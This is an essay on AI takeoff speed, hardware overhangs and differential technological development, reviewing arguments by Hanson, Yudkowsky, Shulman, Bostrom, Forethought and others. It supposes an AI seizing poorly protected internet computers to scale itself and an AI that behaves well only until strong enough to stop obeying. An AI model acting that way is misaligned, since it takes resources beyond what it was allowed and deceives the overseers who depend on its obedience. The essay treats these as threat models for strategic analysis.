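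Yudkowsky questioned the easy efficiency gains, arguing in a comment that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would understand it well enough to make it more intelligent. But even if Hanson was right that the emulations would remain ordinary minds, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would let the same machines run a thousand times as many of them. The easy gains could therefore cause a large burst of growth before they ran out.

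How much a one-year lead matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. A year's lead means about 7% more knowledge if the leader's knowledge doubles every ten years, but 4,096 times as much if it doubles every month. So Hanson could be right about the length of the lead and Shulman about its consequences, provided the leader had enough hardware and its discoveries didn't leak. Yudkowsky remarked, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and replied that most such transitions might be slow, so anyone who expected a fast one needed to show why it would be an exception.

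In *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008), the economist James Miller suggested that the first emulation would leave no hardware to spare. In his scenario, a group with $300 million rents off-peak computing time instead of buying a computer. If it needs only a thousand hours, it can use roughly $3 billion worth of machines. It could therefore run an emulation years before anyone could afford to run one continuously, and the emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Everyone would then know that cheap emulations were coming and have years to react, though Miller feared that governments would use those years to race one another.

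### Whether the leader's advantage compounds

Hanson's main objection to Shulman was that a firm good at making emulations would not necessarily be good at making them cheaper. The leading firm could spend its profits on research, but anyone else with money could fund research too. Yudkowsky replied that the firm with the cheapest emulations could use them as researchers, so it would also have the cheapest research.

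Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and customers will pay $100 an hour for its work. Yudkowsky thought the leader would get its research "wholesale", for $10 an hour, while rivals paid $100, and that this advantage would compound. Hanson answered that the leader's research also costs $100 an hour, because the leader gives up that income by not renting the engineer out. He added that if supplying yourself at cost were such a large advantage, firms would join big cooperatives to do it, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than the separate firms they could be split into.

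Hanson's accounting is correct if the leader can't get more computers, because every hour an emulation spends on research is then an hour it can't spend working for a customer. But with plenty of spare computers, the leader can serve all the customers it wants and still run more emulations for research at $10 an hour. Hanson also expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept emulations, so in the meantime the leader would lose little income by using them for research. The compounding advantage is therefore more plausible when there is a hardware overhang.

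Shulman added that the leader would have good reason not to sell the technology at once, because selling would probably mean losing control of the design, while keeping it secret for a time would let the firm improve it and make it far more valuable. Miller pointed out that a rival could borrow all the money it needed if investors expected it to profit eventually. But the rival would still lack the leader's design, so each dollar would buy it less research until it caught up. How long it took to catch up would again depend on leaks.

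### Yudkowsky and the critical mass

In December 2008, Yudkowsky argued for a stronger effect of extra hardware. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already identified would take fifty years to make. It then takes over poorly protected computers on the internet, or rents machines legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it improve only ten times as fast, those changes now take five years. Every later improvement also applies to 10,000 times as much hardware. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, in which a chain reaction can start because someone adds more of the same bricks.

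Yudkowsky (2013) develops the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

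An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would face a similar delay. In Yudkowsky's explosive case, the AI doesn't have to wait, because it can rewrite its own software and buy or steal existing computers. A hardware overhang makes this easier.

Yudkowsky also thought that extra hardware might raise *k* itself from below 1 to above 1. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million but an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, an improvement to an AI that isn't worth the effort on a small cluster may be worth it on a huge one. Shulman's equation leaves this out because it assumes that every emulation always works on research. If the owners choose between research and other uses, more hardware could revive research that had stalled. Yudkowsky saw "very little way" to put a number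 on the probability.

He also argued in 2008 that self-improvement should either peter out or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which in the power law means an *r* of exactly 1. A reader objected that exponential growth can have any rate, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast. Values of *r* near 1 also give fairly steady growth for a long time. If *r* is 0.9, the time software takes to double its efficiency only slightly more than doubles while efficiency rises a thousandfold. If *r* is 1.1, the doubling time falls by about half. So progress can be slow and fairly steady without *r* being exactly 1, especially if there isn't much hardware.

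At seventeen, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen once computers did the research on faster computers, the idea behind Solomonoff's model. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He expected better algorithms to matter most, and thought an AI would spread to existing machines rather than wait for the next generation of chips. He ranked better-designed minds first, larger or faster minds second, and additional minds third. One piece of evidence was a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves online. The game is weak evidence about copies of an AI, because few people on the team were strong players, they couldn't copy skills from one another, and Kasparov had been reading their discussions.

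Yudkowsky also suggested that an early AI could use most of the available hardware and still improve quickly, because each gain in efficiency would apply to an enormous hardware base, though he was "generally uncertain" about this. The supplement to his book with Soares later made the same point.

### Estimates of r

In 2008 nobody in this debate had an estimate of *r*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects some estimates. Its definition of *r* is equivalent to the one above, as the number of times software doubles when the total research behind it doubles. Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought adjusted such figures to account for improvements the figures leave out, such as new abilities, and guessed that *r* for current AI is between about 1 and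 4.

But these figures come from a period of rapid hardware growth, when researchers could run more and larger experiments every year. Forethought's guess for fixed hardware is lower, between about 0.5 and 2. In Shulman's equation, hardware affects only the speed of progress. If Forethought is right, hardware growth also affects how quickly the returns to research diminish.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of this effect, starting from an *r* of about 4 for recent conditions. They reduce it to 3 because researchers with fixed hardware can't keep increasing their computing power for experiments, and then to 1.7 because they can't look for easy discoveries using amounts of computing power nobody has used before. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because some of the easy improvements will be gone by the time AI can do all AI research. They say the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to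 3.6. A project that could use spare computers could keep adding hardware for a while without waiting for new factories, so its *r* might stay higher than these estimates for fixed hardware.

Progress could be fast even when *r* is below 1. In an example from Forethought, AI takes over all AI research and software first doubles in a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time, and the fifth takes less than five days.

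To estimate how much progress such a loop would produce, Davidson and Houlden ran simulations, drawing *r* and their other assumptions at random from wide ranges. They assumed that software progress would initially speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, and that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit. With hardware fixed, the simulations gave a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would take place in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both hardware and software, so software alone has to make up for the missing hardware growth.

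Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. One possible objection is that training each new AI takes months. But developers can use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training, and when they included this in the model, the results hardly changed.

### Whether fixed computing power caps the speed-up

A stronger objection is that AI researchers have to run experiments, and experiments need computers. If computing power is fixed, extra researchers may eventually have nothing to run their ideas on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this with a standard formula from economics:

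Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is now the amount of research labor, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The parameter *ρ* describes how easily labor can replace computing power. If *ρ* is negative, no amount of labor can raise the pace above *K* · 2^(−1/ρ). This maximum is about 30 times today's pace when *ρ* is −0.2 and about six times when it is −0.4.

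Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate close to −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would stop before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Forethought replies that such estimates come from industries in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated AI research might increase labor by many orders of magnitude. It adds that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones, and that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments.

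According to Forethought, the number of experiments the world could run at nearly the scale of the biggest training runs had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, but algorithms had kept improving. This is good evidence against the objection that fixed hardware would strictly limit progress because it can support only a fixed number of these large experiments. It is weaker evidence about smaller experiments, since total computing power was growing throughout those years.

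The note's author thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would matter little until research labor had grown about 100,000-fold. The author gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year. This is lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60%, but for a much larger change, since three years of progress at recent rates correspond to about a thousandfold increase.

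The cap in this formula rises in proportion to computing power. If *ρ* is −0.2 and a project obtains ten times as many computers, the cap rises from about 30 times today's pace to about 300 times. A bottleneck in computing power would therefore limit a project that could not get more machines much more than one that reached human-level AI during a large hardware overhang.

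## Differential technological development: changing the order in which inventions arrive

If spare computers would speed up takeoff, it matters whether AI software arrives before or after chips improve further. Bostrom (2002) made a general case for trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, six years before the earliest documented mention of a hardware overhang. *Existential Risks* surveyed dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One of its recommendations was *differential technological development*, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

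### Why change the order instead of banning things

Bostrom thought that some people would evade most bans. Because there are many independent countries and surveillance is limited, he thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology that could be very profitable, particularly one that needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does only a little damage, but not for microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild, because a single release could be fatal. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom wanted defenses against such robots to exist before many countries could use them as weapons.

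Bostrom later turned the assumption behind this advice into the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) restated the principle in terms of existential risk, the danger of such permanent catastrophes. There he also explicitly favored technologies that protect against natural dangers.

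Even if the conjecture is true, people may have a lot of influence over timing, because "eventually" can be a long time. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Charles Babbage, who conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough.

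Sandberg also reviewed past attempts to ban technologies and found none that was fully effective. Bans worked best when a technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide and enforce. In the 1990s, the US government largely failed to stop encryption software from spreading abroad, because code is easy to move. By contrast, countries agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. AI software, like encryption, is easy to copy and widely wanted. Chips need large factories, but demand for them is just as strong. These cases make Bostrom's assumption plausible for AI, though Sandberg chose them as illustrations and they can't show that any technology is inevitable.

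### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book distinguished two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. *State risk* accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. If countries with nuclear weapons have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization each year, the chance over a century is about 10%. *Step risk* comes from a transition and is faced only once. People will face the danger of building the first superhuman AI once, whether they build it in 2040 or 2080, and waiting reduces that danger only if they use the time well. A patient who has a dangerous illness and needs a dangerous operation faces both kinds of risk. Waiting gives the surgeon time to practice but leaves the patient ill for longer.

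In 2002, Bostrom thought this comparison favored speed. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers. For example, it could shorten the period between the first destructive microscopic robots and adequate defenses against them, whereas developing the robots first would do little to make superintelligence safer. By 2014, he thought it would probably be bad for machine intelligence to arrive sooner. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he disliked fast hardware progress in large part because he judged the state risk of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. He still held the same principle, so the principle alone can't show whether earlier AI is better.

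Nick Beckstead tried to compare these risks in *Differential technological development* (2015), a post for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was considering which sciences to fund. Using a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, Beckstead found the net effect of faster AI progress unclear and very sensitive to numbers that are hard to estimate. The model left out the hardware overhang, which Beckstead listed among the important considerations still to examine. It also assumed that other dangers were spread evenly over the century, and Beckstead showed why this matters. Hastening AI reduces state risk only if some other danger would have been present during the years it saves. If advanced AI were due in 2050 and advanced nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 would not change the danger from nanotechnology, because AI would have arrived first anyway.

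According to the reading group's guide, Kenzi Amodei suspected that Bostrom had underestimated state risk. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no civilization that has spread among them, so at least one step from a star to such a civilization, known as the *Great Filter*, must be extremely hard. If it lies in humanity's future, something usually stops civilizations at about our stage. A runaway AI is an unlikely cause, because it would probably spread through space and be as visible as the civilization it replaced. Amodei concluded that other dangers, including unknown ones, deserved more weight.

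Members of the reading group raised two objections. An AI might destroy its makers without leaving their planet, and the known dangers other than AI don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization. The second objection makes it more likely that the hard step is in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. If so, the absence of visible alien civilizations is no reason to speed up AI.

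### Technologies that bring others with them

Changing the order is harder when there is a *technology coupling*, meaning that work on one technology tends to lead to another, either because the second depends on the first or because it is an obvious next step. Bostrom's main example was brain emulation and AI modeled on the brain.

Suppose a protective technology is due in 2040 and a dangerous one that builds on it is due in 2045. If a funder brings the protective technology forward to 2030, the dangerous one may arrive in 2035. The gap would still be five years, and both would arrive in a less prepared world.

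AI is tightly coupled to chips if hardware limits its progress, but only loosely if software does. The coupling may also run the other way, because AI programs that work well give companies a reason to buy and design more chips, as they have in the 2020s. A project that hurried AI software to shrink the overhang might therefore speed up hardware too, and lose some of the benefit.

### Safety knowledge before AI capability

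Muehlhauser and Salamon applied Bostrom's idea to knowledge in their 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Their term, *differential intellectual progress*, means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this means solving the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety faster than the problems of making AI more capable. Convergence Analysis considers broader concepts like this one more useful than Bostrom's original, but notes that people often use the terms without defining them clearly.

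Under this version, how much people understand at each stage of AI's development matters more than how much they understand in a given year. Brian Tomasik made a similar point about economic growth in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). Suppose AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size. If slow growth takes 40 years to reach that size and society's preparation improves by 2 points a year, preparation rises by 80 points. If fast growth raises the improvement to 3 points a year but brings AI in 20 years, preparation rises by only 60. Tomasik imagined medieval people developing technology so quickly that they were on the verge of building general AI. Their institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of learning.

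Tomasik also gave reasons to doubt that slower is better. He thought the world was in fairly good condition, and that waiting might mean building AI during another cold war. Shulman had pointed out to him that AI progress may be only loosely tied to economic growth. If slow growth led to wars, and those wars led to an AI arms race, AI could even arrive sooner.

Safety research doesn't change the size of a hardware overhang, but it could make AI less dangerous whether AI arrives early or late, so people who disagree about timing can still support it. However, some of this research, such as work on understanding how an AI learns, may help developers make AI more capable as well as safer.

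### Two ways to apply the principle to an overhang

To apply Bostrom's principle to a hardware overhang, people first have to decide which technology is dangerous. If it is AI software, the principle implies delaying it until they know how to make it safe, and accepting that more spare computing power may build up in the meantime. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik thought digital intelligence would almost inevitably far surpass humans if technology kept advancing, but he wanted governments to fund AI research less. He mainly wanted to prevent suffering, possibly including suffering in computer programs, so people with other values might weigh the drawbacks of delay differently.

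A recent proposal for delay rests on much the same assumption as Bostrom's. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The group wants to delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

If the danger instead lies in the growing stock of computers, it is better to have AI software before chips improve further, and differential technological development favors speeding it up. Anyone persuaded by Shulman and Sandberg that late AI would arrive abruptly could argue this way. If computing power doubles every 18 months, finding the software five years sooner cuts the overhang to about a tenth but leaves five fewer years to prepare. Which policy is better depends largely on whether the step risk of AI comes more from how abruptly it arrives or from how little people understand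 it when it does.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence might protect people from other technologies, which is another reason to hurry. But superintelligence would also help create those technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of technological progress into years or months. New weapons and the defenses against them could then arrive close together. Their order would matter as much as before, but people would have much less time to influence it.

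### Who could change the order

In 2002, Bostrom conceded that how much "we" can affect the pace of technology depends on who "we" are. Governments have sped up some technologies. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. The writers who worried about overhangs mostly worked at small institutes. Tomasik quoted a LessWrong commenter who said that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything else can outweigh a change in its pace. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow economic growth but greatly speed up research with military uses.

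Tomasik also warned that if only the more careful people slowed down, they would be less likely to win the race. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) treats the difficulty as one for society as a whole, which would have to align its values and institutions, above all the market, with the principle.

Speeding up a protective technology takes less agreement than holding back a dangerous one. A single funder can pay for useful research that everyone else has overlooked, but a dangerous technology stays unbuilt only if everyone able to build it refrains. Sandberg calls this second problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If 50 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful project is worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 92%. Small institutes could therefore expect to achieve more by funding safety research,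 which was still neglected, than by trying to delay AI or chips. But one laboratory can also hurry AI software on its own to avoid an overhang, so this could happen even if the argument for it is wrong and only one capable group believes it.

### Second-guessing and long chains of reasoning

Some arguments for speeding up a technology rely on predicting how other people will react. Tomasik described one kind, which Bostrom called *second-guessing*. According to this argument, people won't take a technology's risks seriously until they see it working, so those who fear it should help develop it now, while it is too weak to do much harm. Otherwise a "capability overhang" will build up, and later progress will be more sudden. A member of the reading group suggested advancing robotics for a similar reason, because visible progress in robots might make the public worry more about AI. Tomasik and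 Bostrom were both skeptical. Tomasik pointed out that such reasoning can justify any speed, since going slower leaves more time to think and going faster alarms people sooner.

The argument from a hardware overhang is stronger in one respect, because spare computing power can build up whether or not anyone is alarmed. But using it to justify faster AI research still requires five claims to be true: that AI is limited by software, that chips will keep improving, that weaker AI systems won't already be using the extra power, that running many copies of an AI would make takeoff much faster, and that a faster takeoff would be worse than having less time to prepare. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

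*Superintelligence 27* gave a similar warning about "brittle arguments" in Bostrom's chapter on hardware and emulation. A mistake in such an argument can turn helpful advice into harmful advice. For instance, if AI is limited by hardware, there would be little overhang to remove, and more efficient software would only let developers build the first human-level system sooner, leaving the world less time to prepare.

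Doubts of this kind lead some people to support progress in general. GiveWell's *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* argues that faster global development improves humanity's odds of an extremely bright future. Beckstead's post also presumes technological development is good by default and calls the ability to predict and plan for such matters "highly limited". According to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, people who study how to promote progress often respond that nobody can influence the long-term future in a controlled way.

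However, faster general progress would not reduce a hardware overhang. Suppose software research and chip development both went twice as fast. The delay between computers becoming powerful enough to run the software and the software being written would be half as long, but computing power would double twice as often, so the overhang would be the same size and would arrive in half the time.

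## Building AI sooner: a gentler transition against less time to prepare

People who want a smaller overhang therefore have to speed up AI software without also speeding up hardware. Takeoff might then last longer, but the world would have fewer years to prepare for it. This is worthwhile only if a slow takeoff is much safer than a fast one and the extra time during takeoff makes up for the years lost before it.

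### Why a slower takeoff might be safer

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg gave several reasons to fear a late breakthrough that leads almost at once to an intelligence explosion. After decades of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared. Researchers would have little time to make the AIs docile. Whoever came first would gain a large advantage, which would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

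Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer whose lead is shorter than six months would fall behind if it stopped to add the mechanism, so it may be tempted to skip it. Bostrom was writing about close races, but the speed of takeoff matters too. A company that loses its lead may lose any chance to influence what happens next if takeoff lasts weeks, but only some customers if it lasts decades. However, a slow takeoff gives more rivals time to catch up, so the race may be closer even though winning it matters less.

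The hardware the first AI needs could affect how long people have to react. IEET's 2011 article on the intelligence explosion compares two cases. If the first human-level AI needs an extremely expensive and unusual supercomputer, and its owners move slowly, the AI might take five years to double its intelligence. If it runs on ordinary computers with open-source software, doubling might take two months. Ten doublings would then take fifty years in the first case and twenty months in the second. The second case resembles a hardware overhang, because the owners can easily add more machines.

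In August 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, made the fullest early argument that a slower takeoff is better. They argued that safety researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take, so much of their work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study something close to the real system, which might make their work several times more valuable. More people would also take the danger seriously once it looked imminent. They thought public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and that this could produce perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.

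If a slow takeoff would allow far more safety work than the years before it, even a small increase in its probability could justify losing a lot of preparation time. Suppose researchers would normally do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work before human-level AI, and a slow takeoff would add another 100,000. Hurrying AI software might eliminate half of the early work, or 500 researcher-years. If it also made a slow takeoff just one percentage point more likely, the expected gain would be 1,000 researcher-years. But this calculation counts all work equally, and the early work might include discoveries that later researchers need before they can start.

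Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised pushing toward slow takeoff whenever there was a chance, while directing most safety research at fast takeoff. Few people would have time to work on safety during a fast takeoff, so research done beforehand would make more difference. Cotton-Barratt and Ord didn't mention hardware overhangs or recommend building AI sooner.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied this argument to *neuromorphic* AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. People worried about AI safety had opposed it because it would probably be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear design. But a system that is hard to understand may also be hard for the AI itself to improve, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI. They were willing to accept a less controllable first system in return for more time to deal with it, which would be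 a mistake if control failed before anyone could use the extra time.

### One power or several

Bostrom accepted that a slower takeoff might make AI easier to control. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, he also thought it would make a *multipolar outcome* more likely, where several powers compete after the transition, and he considered this bad. The alternative is a *singleton*, a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a dictator, an AI or a democratic world government. A fast takeoff makes a singleton more likely because the first project may get far ahead before anyone can respond.

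Bostrom's 2017 paper explains what might go wrong without one. At some stage of technology, attack may become much easier than defense. If engineering a microbe that could wreck the natural environment were cheap but guarding against it were very expensive, a release would become more likely as more independent groups acquired the technology. Agreement among all of them might be the only protection.

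Another danger was to the AIs themselves. If a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run and earns $10, its owner has a reason to make another copy. Owners keep adding copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $1. There might then be enormous numbers of AIs, possibly able to suffer, working as hard as possible for just enough to pay for the computers they run on. A country could pass laws to protect them, but the owners could move the software abroad.

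Cotton-Barratt and Ord were undecided about multipolar outcomes. They said such an outcome would probably stay closer to the existing balance of power, at least at first, giving people more time to work on safety. It would also make the world less dependent on one AI, which might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop obeying. Bostrom doubted that many AIs would protect people. If developers copied the same design, all the AIs might share a flaw. Even AIs that competed with one another might not care about humans, just as competition among early humans did little for other human-like species.

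Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik expected a slow takeoff in which many comparable systems would balance one another for a while. But he thought a singleton would probably emerge eventually, because competition is unstable and a ruler who can reprogram its servants does not have to fear rebellion. If he was right, a slow takeoff might only postpone the singleton, but the delay could still be valuable because more people would have a chance to influence what kind of singleton it was.

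### Who argued for building AI sooner

Sandberg promised to check the analysis further, then discussed speeding up AI software as only one of several responses. If AI seemed to be limited by software, he first suggested preparing institutions for an unexpected breakthrough. Researchers would need to recognize the danger, and incentives would be needed to limit arms races and the spread of the technology. He thought this would be very hard because few people would maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely.

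Another possibility was to remove the obstacles to AI software, but Sandberg called this "presumably very hard", since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. He blamed slow progress on serial bottlenecks. If these are as severe as he thought, a large overhang is likely, but money spent on AI research can do little to prevent it. More money would speed up AI a lot only if the bottlenecks were less severe, and in that case companies might remove them once AI looked profitable.

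In 2012 the developers of OpenCog, an open-source project to build human-level AI, recommended developing advanced AI "sooner not later". They reasoned that better computers, programming languages and algorithms would allow anyone working on the same ideas ten years later to make faster progress. AI was then advancing so slowly that they saw no danger of it outrunning research on AI ethics. They wanted serious development to begin while this was still true, before better tools allowed people with little interest in ethics to rush ahead.

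This argument is about the pace of research before AI reaches human level, as well as what happens afterward. It has a gap, because starting early helps only if the project finishes early. A project that began in 2012 and took thirty years would run its finished AI on the computers of 2042, and in the meantime it might have taught other developers how to use those computers. The OpenCog team also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was already doing the work it recommended. The team proposed other safeguards, such as having AIs consult people when they modify themselves, and said it could not guarantee that any of its proposals would work.

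Others discussed faster AI with little emphasis on the overhang. In 2017, Bostrom thought AI might arrive sooner if developers published more of their code and discoveries. Earlier AI would let people enjoy its benefits sooner but give them less time to prepare, he wrote, and superintelligence might arrive in time to prevent other catastrophes. He found the overall effect uncertain for anyone who cares equally about present and future generations. He also thought this effect mattered fairly little in deciding how open developers should be, because openness would probably change the speed of AI only modestly.

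Bostrom mentioned a hardware overhang only in connection with who would win the race. When every group has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, large groups have a huge advantage. When everyone shares their discoveries and only one is missing, a small group may find it. His simple model assumes that each researcher finds a given idea at a rate *r* per year. A lone researcher working for *y* years then finds all *k* necessary ideas with probability

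p^k, where p = 1 − e^(−ry)

The chance of success is the chance of finding any one idea, raised to the power of the number of ideas needed. Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea in the time available. A group of ten then has about a 63% chance. If success takes five ideas, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If only one idea is missing, it is less than seven times as likely. With a hardware overhang, the small team that finds the last idea may also have enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion. This is a reason to worry about openness when an overhang exists, but Bostrom didn't use it to argue for hurrying.

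Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, was also highly uncertain about the net effect of faster AI on existential risk. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) records his view that faster AI might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations offset this, including the possibility of using AI against other dangers. The summary doesn't mention overhangs, but it includes another argument for working on AI early, which is that a funder worried about safety could make the field more careful by joining it, even if some of the projects it paid for made advanced AI arrive sooner. That argument depends on who does the research, so it would apply even if there were no spare computers.

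### Whether safety research needs years or people

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether a world economy growing at 1% a year would be safer than one growing at 4%. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals remain good for people even as it improves itself. Yudkowsky thought friendly AI would require deep mathematical insights that build on one another. Unfriendly AI would be easier to assemble from many separate pieces, so it would benefit more from additional researchers, and probably also from raw computing power. Slower growth would therefore delay unfriendly AI more than it delayed friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

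Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to increase economic growth. He wasn't proposing that anyone damage the economy. He expected such efforts to have very little effect and thought many would be risky. Slower growth would presumably delay both chips and AI software, so it might leave the hardware overhang about the same size. But his reason for wanting more time also counts against hurrying AI software by itself.

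The disagreement with Cotton-Barratt and Ord is about how well people can divide up safety research. Suppose safe AI requires forty discoveries, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. If AI arrives in thirty years and takes off in a week, researchers will have made thirty discoveries. If AI arrives in twenty years and takeoff lasts five years, they will have made only twenty-five, however many people join during takeoff. But if the work divides up perfectly and a hundred times as many people join, those five years will produce as much research as five hundred years at the earlier rate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledged that doing some work in sequence is valuable, but thought the amount of extra work would probably matter more. They added that a slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential work.

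One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that seems to require a single train of thought, and that mathematicians had explored new fields quickly this way. Nobody in the discussion had measurements from AI safety, which was still a tiny field.

Yudkowsky's position also fits poorly with the usual case for a large overhang. Sandberg expected spare computers to accumulate because AI software needs rare insights that extra researchers and hardware can't easily replace. Yudkowsky thought both could help considerably in building unfriendly AI. If he was right, faster chips should bring unfriendly AI sooner, leaving less time for an overhang to build up. The two men could still both be partly right if AI needs a few rare insights and safe AI needs many more.

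Christiano thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on too many separate claims. He gave less than a 1% chance that all of them were true, and thought the harm from economic growth would be small even then. Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into a long list of supposedly necessary steps. Some steps may be unnecessary, other routes may lead to the same result, and the later steps may become much more likely once the earlier ones have happened. A skeptic could have used such a list to make a moon landing look almost impossible. The same problem arises if someone multiplies the probabilities of the assumptions behind a hardware overhang as if they were independent. For example, if AI turns out to be software-limited for a long time, a single new idea becomes more likely to cause a large jump.

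Another reader raised the overhang directly, suggesting that if Babbage had built his calculating machine, people would have begun programming and working on friendly AI much earlier. They might then have faced the problem with something like the computers of the 1970s, and with no overhang. But a working machine might also have started the computer industry a century early, giving chipmakers more time as well as programmers. The overhang would be smaller only if software gained more from the early start than hardware did.

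### The trade-off in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the answer can depend on the overhang. Suppose that building human-level AI this year would carry a 20% step risk, the one-time danger of the transition. Each year of preparation reduces it by 0.5 percentage points. Each year of waiting also adds 0.1 points of state risk, the danger from everything else that might go wrong in the meantime. After a delay of *T* years, the total risk in percent is roughly

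20 − 0.5T + 0.1T = 20 − 0.4T

Waiting therefore makes the world safer. Now suppose that hardware keeps improving during the delay, and that the resulting overhang adds 0.7 points a year to the step risk because takeoff will be faster. The total becomes

20 − 0.5T + 0.1T + 0.7T = 20 + 0.3T

| Delay | Total risk without an overhang | Total risk with an overhang |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 years | 20% | 20% |
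| 10 years | 16% | 23% |
| 20 years | 12% | 26% |

With the extra term, waiting makes the world more dangerous, although people prepare just as well as before. The answer changes when the overhang adds more than 0.4 points a year. (Adding the risks together slightly overstates the total, because a catastrophe can happen only once, but this doesn't change which choice is better.)

These numbers are only illustrations. None of the writers in this debate measured how much a year of overhang adds to the danger of AI, and they had no examples of takeoff to study. Their arguments support at most the claim that it adds some danger if AI is software-limited.

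Someone who accepts the figure of 0.7 might still not want to hurry. If AI is hardware-limited, waiting creates little or no overhang, and the extra term disappears. Someone unsure whether hardware or software is the limit should multiply 0.7 by the probability that AI is software-limited. With these numbers, hurrying reduces the expected risk only if that probability is above about 57%.

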